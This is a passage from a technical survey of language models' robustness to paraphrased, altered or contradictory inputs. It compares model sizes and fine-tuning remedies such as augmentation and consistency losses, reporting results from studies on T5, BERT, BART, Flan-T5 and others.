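The opposite trend appears when the text contradicts what a model has learned. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on Natural Questions, then replaced the answer in each test passage. On training questions and on new questions with familiar answers, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. On questions with unfamiliar answers, it rose only for the largest models.

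A weakness of this comparison is that each model's ratio covers a different selection of questions. The test that Li and colleagues built for knowledge-aware fine-tuning avoids this problem because it used the same questions for all five models. These were two sizes of T5 and three sizes of PaLM (8 billion to 540 billion parameters).

Larger models followed the altered passages less often, both before fine-tuning and after several kinds of it, even though they were better at answering ordinary trivia questions from a passage. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning raised the largest PaLM's score on altered passages to 24 times its score after ordinary fine-tuning. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the ordinary version followed the altered passage at most about 4% of the time, compared with 15% for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

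Li and colleagues also tested whether models ignore irrelevant passages. They used SQuAD 2.0 questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and counted how often a model didn't copy its answer from the passage. Size had no clear effect on this score, which fell slightly from the smaller to the larger T5 and from the 8- to the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Larger models were thus no better at ignoring irrelevant passages, though they ignored relevant ones more often.

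### Why size helps on one test and hurts on another

A model that ignored its input passage and always answered correctly from memory would get a perfect score on a paraphrase test, because paraphrasing doesn't change the answer, but it would fail every item on an answer-replacement test. Larger models have memorized more facts, which makes them more like this hypothetical model, so their added knowledge can raise their paraphrase scores and lower their answer-replacement scores.

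On Dr.Spider and Spider-Syn, a larger model benefits from knowing more about language, such as which words can refer to the same column. Memorized facts can't explain the results, since the test databases do not appear in fine-tuning and the model has to write a new query.

The tests therefore measure different abilities, and a model can do well on one and not the other. The T5 results favour a larger model for turning questions into database queries. But a larger model needs fine-tuning to answer from documents that may contradict what it learned in pretraining. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning greatly improved this ability even in the largest PaLM model.

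### Limits to the gains from size

Even on tests where larger models do better, the gains are uneven. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including five sizes of T5. One task was to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. For this task, they used an ordinary test set and 53 groups of simple examples from CheckList, a method for testing one skill at a time. Some groups test whether a model handles synonyms, names or negation, and others test whether its answer stays the same after a change that should not affect it.

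Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but one of the smallest scored only 51% on CheckList. No model exceeded 95% on even half of the CheckList groups, and on seven groups no model exceeded 60%. T5 with three or 11 billion parameters did better than the smaller T5 models, but accuracy levelled off well below 100%. On several groups, accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. Two newer decoder-only models with 13 billion parameters did no better than the largest T5.

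They also tested Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters on contrast sets, which are small groups of nearly identical items, often with different right answers. The model was often right on the original item but wrong on at least one other item in the group. Asking it to write out its reasoning hardly changed this.

### Size, training data and training length

Comparing models within one family isolates the effect of size only if they were otherwise trained the same way. The T5 models meet this condition fairly well. The two Mistral models in Choi's test come from different generations, so the later one may be more consistent because of newer data or methods.

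In the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, RoBERTa models with the same number of parameters became more consistent as the amount of pre-training text increased. Developers usually train larger models on more data or for longer, so differences between finished models that seem to come from size can come from data or training time instead.

Fine-tuning data can matter as much as model size. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the largest T5 on WANLI, a higher-quality collection of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model was only 78.3% accurate on ordinary WANLI items, but it kept its accuracy on several difficult test sets where models trained on older collections failed. Some of those models were over 90% accurate on ordinary items from their own collections. Longpre and colleagues lowered T5's memorization ratio by improving its training passages, without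 changing its size.

The effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks described in words, is harder to separate from the effect of size, because developers often release only tuned versions of their larger models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that tuned models were less sensitive to wording than their untuned counterparts. It also found that sensitivity fell sharply when the prompt included one worked example instead of none, even though the model was the same.

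*PromptRobust* gives the clearest sign that training can matter more than size. It altered the instruction in the prompt but left the text to process unchanged. For most models, a program searched for typos, synonyms and other changes that lowered the score. The table gives the average relative drop in score.

| Model | Parameters | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large (encoder-decoder) | 0.8 billion | 13% |
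| Flan-UL2 (encoder-decoder) | 20 billion | 8% |
| Llama 2 chat (decoder-only) | 13 billion | 51% |
| Vicuna (decoder-only) | 13 billion | 69% |

Across model families, the drop in performance when inputs were changed has no clear relation to model size. Flan-T5-large has about a sixteenth of the parameters of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and its performance dropped a quarter as much. Within the Llama 2 family, which has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, larger models were usually more robust, and chat-tuned versions generally did better than untuned ones.

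Both encoder-decoders were Flan-trained on a large collection of labelled tasks, and *PromptRobust* suggests that this training may explain their stability. The training may also have included some of the tasks in the test. If so, the models could perform those tasks even with a damaged instruction, and their small performance drops would partly reflect earlier training on them.

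## Trials of fine-tuning remedies: altered training examples and consistency losses

Developers can rarely repeat a released model's pre-training, and a larger model may cost too much to run, but they can change how they fine-tune the model. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. A consistency loss penalizes the model for treating two versions of the same input differently. Combining the two reduced BART's sensitivity to speakers' names, and adding substituted passages to the training data nearly stopped T5 from repeating memorized answers. Trials with reworded inputs have had more mixed results.

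### Paraphrased questions

Gan and Ng (2019) ran an early trial on SQuAD in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*. They trained a Transformer to paraphrase a question so that it includes a suggested word or phrase from a large paraphrase database. In a question about subscriber numbers, changing "What was happening to" to "What was going on with" changed a model's answer from "flattened" to "growth".

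Their test set has 1,062 paraphrases that two human raters approved. They then added 25,000 paraphrases to the training data without human review. Many of these were probably faulty, because raters found that only 78% of a more strictly filtered sample kept the original meaning. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for BERT and two older models, all of which answer by marking a phrase in the passage.

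| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, after retraining | Full SQuAD test, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 84.0 → 83.8 |
| DrQA | 67.3 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 69.0 → 68.7 |
| BiDAF | 67.8 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 67.7 → 67.5 |

Retraining on paraphrased questions brought DrQA's score on paraphrases back up to its score on the original questions, but BERT recovered only about a quarter of the points it had lost. The same program generated the training and test paraphrases, so the gains may be smaller on questions that people reword freely.

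Gan and Ng also rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. For example, one passage says that *Doctor Who* has been televised since 1963 and that filming in high definition started in 2009. When the question about high definition used the word "televised", the model answered 1963. BERT's accuracy was 82% on the original questions and 57% on the rewritten ones. Retraining on 25,000 questions paraphrased with words from their passages raised its accuracy on the rewritten questions to 70%, or seven more correct answers. BiDAF gained five correct answers and DrQA one. The retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

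### Paraphrased task descriptions for T5

Raffel and colleagues found that T5 learns about equally well from differently worded task labels, which left open what happens when the wording changes after fine-tuning. Hudson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Ask me in your own words*, tested this with T5-base on decaNLP, a benchmark that presents every task as a question about a text, such as "Is this sentence positive or negative?" for sentiment. They used the seven tasks that have one fixed question for every item, and collected 100 paraphrases of each question from crowdworkers after rejecting about a quarter of the submissions.

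During training, the fixed question in each example was replaced with a random choice from seventy paraphrases written for that task. The other thirty paraphrases were for testing, so the model had seen the tasks but not the test wordings. Each task has its own measure, and the last row gives their sum.

| Task | Fixed question, ordinary training | Fixed question, paraphrase training | New wording, ordinary training | New wording, paraphrase training |
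|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German | 31.8 | 31.0 | 25.6 | 31.3 |
| News summaries | 31.9 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 76.8 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | 91.2 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 87.9 |
| Tracking requests in a dialogue | 85.3 | 80.8 | 75.1 | 79.1 |
| Database queries | 58.9 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Resolving pronouns | 54.9 | 48.8 | 44.2 | 48.1 |
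| Sum | 430.8 | 412.4 | 388.7 | 403.2 |

Paraphrase training shrank T5's gap between the fixed question and new wordings from 42.1 to 9.2 points. More than half of that reduction came from an 18.4-point drop in the total score on the fixed question, while the total on new wordings rose by 14.5. For T5, the remedy is worthwhile only if users will word the task in their own way. MQAN, an older encoder-decoder, benefited more clearly. Its total on new wordings rose from 245.0 to 370.9, and its total on the fixed questions also rose slightly.

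Hudson and Al Moubayed also tried to teach the models about paraphrases in general by adding a task, in four versions, in which they recognized or wrote paraphrases. T5 learned the task but still did not respond to paraphrased questions in the same way, and its total on new wordings was between 367.7 and 385.4, lower than with ordinary training.

### Paraphrased passages

In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) paraphrased SQuAD's passages by translating them into another language and back, leaving the questions unchanged. Translating through Spanish lowered RoBERTa-large's F1 score by only 1.6%, but translating through Hindi lowered it by 20%, probably in part because the translation was worse.

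They then built a hard test of 158 questions. RoBERTa-large had answered each one correctly from the original passage but wrongly from the paraphrase, and GPT-3.5 had judged that a person could still answer it from the paraphrase. Five other models lost between 42% and 50% of their F1 on this test. These figures greatly overstate the effect of ordinary paraphrasing, because the test contains only items on which a similar model had failed. Many of the items may also be faulty, since only 69% of GPT-3.5's approvals were right when checked against human judgments.

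To improve the models, Wu and colleagues added 8,075 questions whose passages they had translated into Finnish and back. The table shows F1 before and after.

| Model | Original passages | Paraphrased passages |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 73.5 → 73.6 | 39.1 → 36.2 |
| BERT-large | 81.7 → 85.8 | 40.7 → 43.6 |
| SpanBERT-large | 84.7 → 89.0 | 42.6 → 48.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 92.6 → 93.5 | 54.2 → 55.8 |
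| DeBERTa-large | 93.6 → 94.8 | 49.7 → 51.8 |

The four larger models improved by nearly the same amount on paraphrased passages as on the original ones, so the gap between the two hardly changed, and for BERT it grew slightly. The extra data therefore seems to have made these models better at the task in general without making them much less sensitive to wording. The gains were also small. After retraining, BERT gave two more exactly correct answers out of 158.

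### Attacked articles for BART summarizers

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, fine-tuned BART-large on news articles with words replaced by a program called SummAttacker. The program uses the summarizer itself to choose each replacement:

1. It finds the word that receives the most cross-attention at any step of writing the summary, leaving out people's names and locations.
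2. It has BART propose ten words that would fit in the same place, and discards antonyms.
3. It picks the word whose vector differs from the original in the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct summary.

In Gigaword, whose texts average 70 words, one replacement per text is enough to lower scores. In the longer CNN/DailyMail articles, the program replaces 5% of the tokens. When "defense attorney" became "defense barrister" in one text, BART's summary ended in "defense barris". Human graders rated the altered texts 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5 for how well they made sense, compared with 4.4 for the originals. Some replacements changed the meaning, such as one that turned a wildfire into a bonfire.

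Chen and colleagues found that the replacement words were about four times rarer than the words they replaced, so they added attacked copies of the articles to show BART more unusual words in training. They also varied the decoder's input. In the altered version, the decoder receives at each position a blend of the words it considers likely there instead of the correct word, and the method mixes the resulting vectors with the normal ones in a randomly chosen layer. If $x$ is the article, $y$ its reference summary, $\hat{x}$ the attacked article and $\hat{y}$ the altered decoder input, the total penalty is

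$$-\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid \hat{x}) - \log P(y \mid x, \hat{y}) + \mathcal{L}_c,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_c = D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid x) \,\|\, P(y \mid x, \hat{y})\big) + D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid x) \,\|\, P(y \mid \hat{x})\big).$$

The last term is a consistency loss. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero when the probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as they become more different. Du and colleagues' persuasion score has the same form. The table gives results on attacked articles, including three versions of the method that each leave out one part.

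| Fine-tuning | ROUGE-1, Gigaword | ROUGE-2, Gigaword | ROUGE-2, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.2 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Full method | 38.2 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| Without attacked articles | 36.7 | 18.2 | not tested |
| Without altered decoder input | 37.4 | 18.3 | not tested |
| Without consistency loss | 37.2 | 18.3 | not tested |

The full method raises ROUGE-2 by about three points on Gigaword and six on CNN/DailyMail. Attacked articles contribute most, but removing any single part lowers ROUGE-2 by less than half a point, so the parts' contributions overlap a good deal. The attack still lowers the improved model's ROUGE-2 on Gigaword by 2.2 points.

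The model also did better than ordinary BART on articles with typos and misspellings, but its training data had included typos as well as attacked words. Chen and colleagues did not test paraphrased sentences or documents.

### Augmentation with little training data

Paraphrases might be especially useful when there are few examples to learn from. Najafi and Fyshe (2024), in *RIFF*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six text classification tasks with 16 examples per class. A T5 model wrote eight paraphrases $z_{i,j}$ of each input $x_i$, and the classifier learned to maximize

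$$\sum_i \left[\log P(y_i \mid x_i) + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \log P(y_i \mid z_{i,j})\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label. This counts the eight paraphrases together as much as the original.

RIFF first trained the T5 model with a reward for paraphrases that help the classifier find the correct label. This reward made the paraphrases less varied but closer in meaning to the originals. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded a program for paraphrases that cause errors.

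The table gives accuracy averaged over the six tasks. The last column gives the accuracy when the classifier's predictions are averaged over each test input and eight paraphrases of it.

| Part of the model that training adjusts | No paraphrases | Paraphrases in training | Paraphrases in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.2 |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 82.6 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
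| Input word vectors only | 78.9 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Learned vectors placed before the input (soft prompt) | 76.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 |

Training on paraphrases helps the methods that adjust little of the model and start from a lower score. With the two strongest methods, it changed the score by less than the variation between samples of training data, about one point. Najafi and Fyshe also tested the classifiers on paraphrased inputs alone. Accuracy was lower than on the originals, and training on paraphrases reduced the drop, most of all for soft prompts. As in Gan and Ng's study, the same program wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing.

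The closest trial for keyphrases is *Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Keyphrase Generation* (Garg, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023). They trained an older encoder-decoder, which had no large-scale pre-training, on 1,000 to 8,000 articles and altered the text in several ways. On computer science papers, replacing a tenth of the words in titles and abstracts with synonyms raised F1 from 9.1 to 9.3 with 1,000 papers but lowered it from 22.9 to 22.0 with 8,000. Translating the text into French and back lowered F1 with 1,000 papers and raised it with 4,000. Adding the body of each paper as another training example helped more reliably, perhaps because it is real text with new information.

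Garg and colleagues also tried replacing or masking only the keyphrases. For predicting keyphrases that occur in the text, this generally helped less than changing words at random or translating the text into another language and back. They suggest that altering a few phrases adds too little variety. Another problem could be that the target output stays the same when the input changes. In one example, "knowledge sharing" in the abstract became "noesis sharing", but the correct keyphrase was still "knowledge sharing". Such examples train a model to write the usual term for an unusual one. The alias test that Wu, Ahmad and Chang used on SciBART would count that as an error, because it requires the variant that appears in the text.

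Garg and colleagues scored their models only on unaltered papers, so their trial doesn't show whether augmentation would reduce the losses that Wu, Ahmad and Chang found.

### Generators and classifiers in dialogue systems

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, tested models that turn a user's message into a structured request. For "I want to go to Cambridge", the model should output that the user is looking for an attraction and that the destination is Cambridge. They altered messages in four ways:

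- word changes, such as synonyms, deletions and unfamiliar place names;
- paraphrases by a language model;
- speech-recognition errors, made by turning the text into audio and back;
- hesitations and self-corrections, such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge".

Human graders approved at least 95% of a sample of each kind of altered message. The training data then included altered messages of all four kinds, equal in number to the originals. The table gives F1 on MultiWOZ, a large set of dialogues about travel and bookings, before and after this training.

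| Model | Type | Original messages | Altered messages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Classifier | 93.4 → 93.3 | 87.0 → 91.1 |
| MILU (no pre-training) | Classifier | 91.3 → 91.4 | 84.3 → 88.6 |
| GPT-2 | Generator, decoder-only | 91.5 → 91.6 | 84.7 → 89.3 |
| CopyNet (no pre-training) | Generator, encoder-decoder | 91.0 → 90.5 | 80.3 → 88.6 |

Augmentation recovers more than half of the performance each model lost on altered messages, and barely lowers performance on original ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that classifiers are more robust than generators. The classifiers do lose less, possibly because they can only choose from fixed labels and mark words in the message, while a generator can write anything. But after augmentation the generator CopyNet matches the classifier MILU on altered messages, so the difference may depend as much on the training data as on the type of model.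 BERT stopped improving once there was half as much altered data as original data, while GPT-2 was still improving when there was four times as much.

Paraphrases contributed little to the average gain. BERT's score rose only from 88.5 to 89.5 on paraphrases, but from 82.4 to 89.9 on speech-recognition errors.

### A consistency loss for reworded instructions

Models trained to follow written instructions for many tasks can still depend on the exact wording they saw in training. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) collected 319 instructions for 75 tasks, written by 36 graduate students in language processing. They compared these with instructions from the models' training data. Of the models tested, Flan-T5 and T0++ are versions of T5, and Alpaca is a decoder-only model. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

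| Model | Instructions from training | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 |

Sun and colleagues report a performance drop of 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5 in their introduction but 2.2 points in their results table. The drop did not shrink steadily as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. On seven tasks, the largest Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction it had not seen, which suggests that it relied partly on recognizing the instruction.

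Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a soft prompt. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions for about 1,000 training examples, and trained on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \sum_j \text{KL}\big(\hat{y}_i^{(j)}, \hat{y}_r^{(j)}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss. $\hat{y}_r^{(j)}$ is the model's probability distribution for output token $j$ given the reference instruction $r$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(j)}$ is the distribution given paraphrase $i$. KL is the divergence between these two distributions, weighted by $\lambda = 0.8$. The table shows accuracy on the tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tests.

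| Fine-tuning | Flan-T5 3B, familiar instructions | Flan-T5 3B, new instructions | Alpaca 7B, familiar instructions | Alpaca 7B, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| All weights, paraphrases only | 48.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 | 42.1 |
| All weights, with KL penalty | 47.7 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt, paraphrases only | 55.9 | 52.1 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with KL penalty | 55.9 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

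Training a soft prompt with the penalty improves results on new instructions by 1.8 points for Flan-T5 and 3.7 for Alpaca, and almost all of this gain comes from the penalty. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gains are 0.4 and 2.1 points. Fine-tuning all the weights made both models worse, probably because about 1,000 examples are too few and the models lost skills from their earlier training. The gains are modest, but they carried over from GPT-4's paraphrases to instructions that people wrote.

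### Training a model to check its own answer

Choi encouraged consistency through the training examples instead of a penalty. In each example, the model had to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase, check that the same option is correct for both versions, and then answer. Choi fine-tuned three small models on about 7,200 questions from the RoParQ benchmark by adjusting small matrices added to each one. The table uses the same measure of spread across wordings as the comparison of model sizes, and a lower figure means a more consistent model.

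| Model | Spread, general knowledge | Accuracy, general knowledge | Spread, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 22.0 → 16.2 | 78.1 → 79.8 | 26.4 → 20.1 | 73.8 → 68.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 15.8 → 13.8 | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 | 34.4 → 40.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.9 → 13.2 | 80.2 → 82.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 94.2 → 95.1 |

Choi concludes that fine-tuning can make small models about as consistent as much larger ones. For Llama on general knowledge, fine-tuning closes about half the gap between the small model and the 70-billion-parameter version, whose spread is 10.7. In mathematics, the fine-tuned small Qwen model is much more consistent than the larger Qwen model, but it was already more consistent before fine-tuning.

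Even these gains may not come entirely from learning consistency. The fine-tuned models also received a different test prompt, which told them to paraphrase the question and check the answer, and Choi didn't try this prompt on the original models. For Llama, the choice of questions again exaggerates the improvement. The original model was inconsistent on all of them, so almost any change to it would make it consistent on some.

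### Consistency losses in 2026

A consistency loss alone can make a model useless, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports exactly this result. The 2026 trial trained a model that answers questions about medical images to give matching answers to paraphrases, and the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. Its accuracy fell to chance. The remedy was to add the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, $\mathcal{L}_{acc}$:

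$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[D_{KL}(p_{orig} \,\|\, p_{para}) + D_{KL}(p_{para} \,\|\, p_{orig})\Big] + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{acc},$$

where $p_{orig}$ and $p_{para}$ are the model's probabilities for the original and paraphrased question.

Even with a penalty for wrong answers, a consistency loss does not always help. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to the training of a small classifier that recognizes what a user wants. On one dataset, accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within normal variation. On another, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The classifier's usual training already groups messages with the same label closely together, so the extra loss may add little. The altered messages were also crude, made by swapping, deleting or repeating words.

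*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compared a consistency loss with augmentation alone in a model that controls a robot from written instructions. With the heavier of two weights for the loss, the model succeeded in 84.4% of runs with the original instructions and 81.6% with paraphrases. With the lighter weight, it succeeded in 81.2% and 82.4%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero over 250 paired runs, but the margins of error allow for rewording to lower the success rate by up to 8 points with the heavier weight and 4 with the lighter one. These figures compare original and paraphrased instructions only for models trained with the loss, so they don't show whether the loss adds anything to augmentation.

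In a small study, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on paraphrases that their program had written to expose errors, and they report that this improved accuracy on paraphrased questions. Such paraphrases need careful filtering. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 judged that 87% of the paraphrases from the larger version of the program kept the meaning, compared with 96% of those that DeepSeek-V3 wrote itself.

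### Cost, side effects and transfer

Rewording a task description takes the least work of any kind of augmentation. Hudson and Al Moubayed needed only 490 training paraphrases for all seven tasks, because every item in a task shares the same question. Rewording the inputs themselves requires a paraphrase for each example, so nearly every trial generated them automatically. For RIFF, training the paraphrase generator was about eight times slower than ordinary training, although the classifier could then reuse the same paraphrases throughout. A consistency loss adds further computation because the model has to process both versions of each input, and in the trial on user requests, training took 3.4 times as long.

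Some methods also need more computation after training. RIFF's best results require nine predictions per input, and Choi's models write a paraphrase before each answer. Chen and colleagues' summarizers and Sun and colleagues' soft prompts need only one ordinary run per input.

The effect of these remedies on scores for the original inputs ranges from a small gain to a serious loss. Training on Gan and Ng's general paraphrases lowered scores by 0.3 points or less, and training on Liu and colleagues' altered messages lowered them by at most half a point. Scores fell further for T5 on its familiar task questions, for Llama on mathematics, and for the instruction-tuned models whose weights Sun and colleagues retrained. These models had already learned the original task well, so training them on new wordings or a new way of answering could lower their scores more.

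In the clearest test of transfer, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on all four kinds of altered message, then repeated the training with each kind left out in turn.

| Altered messages in the test | No altered training data | All four kinds in training | All kinds except the one in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | 91.0 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| Paraphrases | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| Speech-recognition errors | 82.4 | 89.9 | 83.5 |
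| Hesitations and self-corrections | 86.0 | 92.7 | 85.2 |

When the augmented training data lack the kind of change in the test, BERT scores about the same as it does without augmentation. For example, training on synonyms and deleted words does not help it handle self-corrections. MILU showed the same pattern. This comparison did not include the generators, so it is unknown whether they would transfer any better.

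Augmentation helped somewhat with real speech, which mixes several kinds of change. Liu and colleagues had people speak 240 requests in their own words and ran the recordings through speech recognition. BERT's F1 on the resulting text rose from 65.2 to 69.1 with augmentation, still far below its 93.3 on the original test set. Its errors involving unfamiliar wording fell only from 21 to 20.
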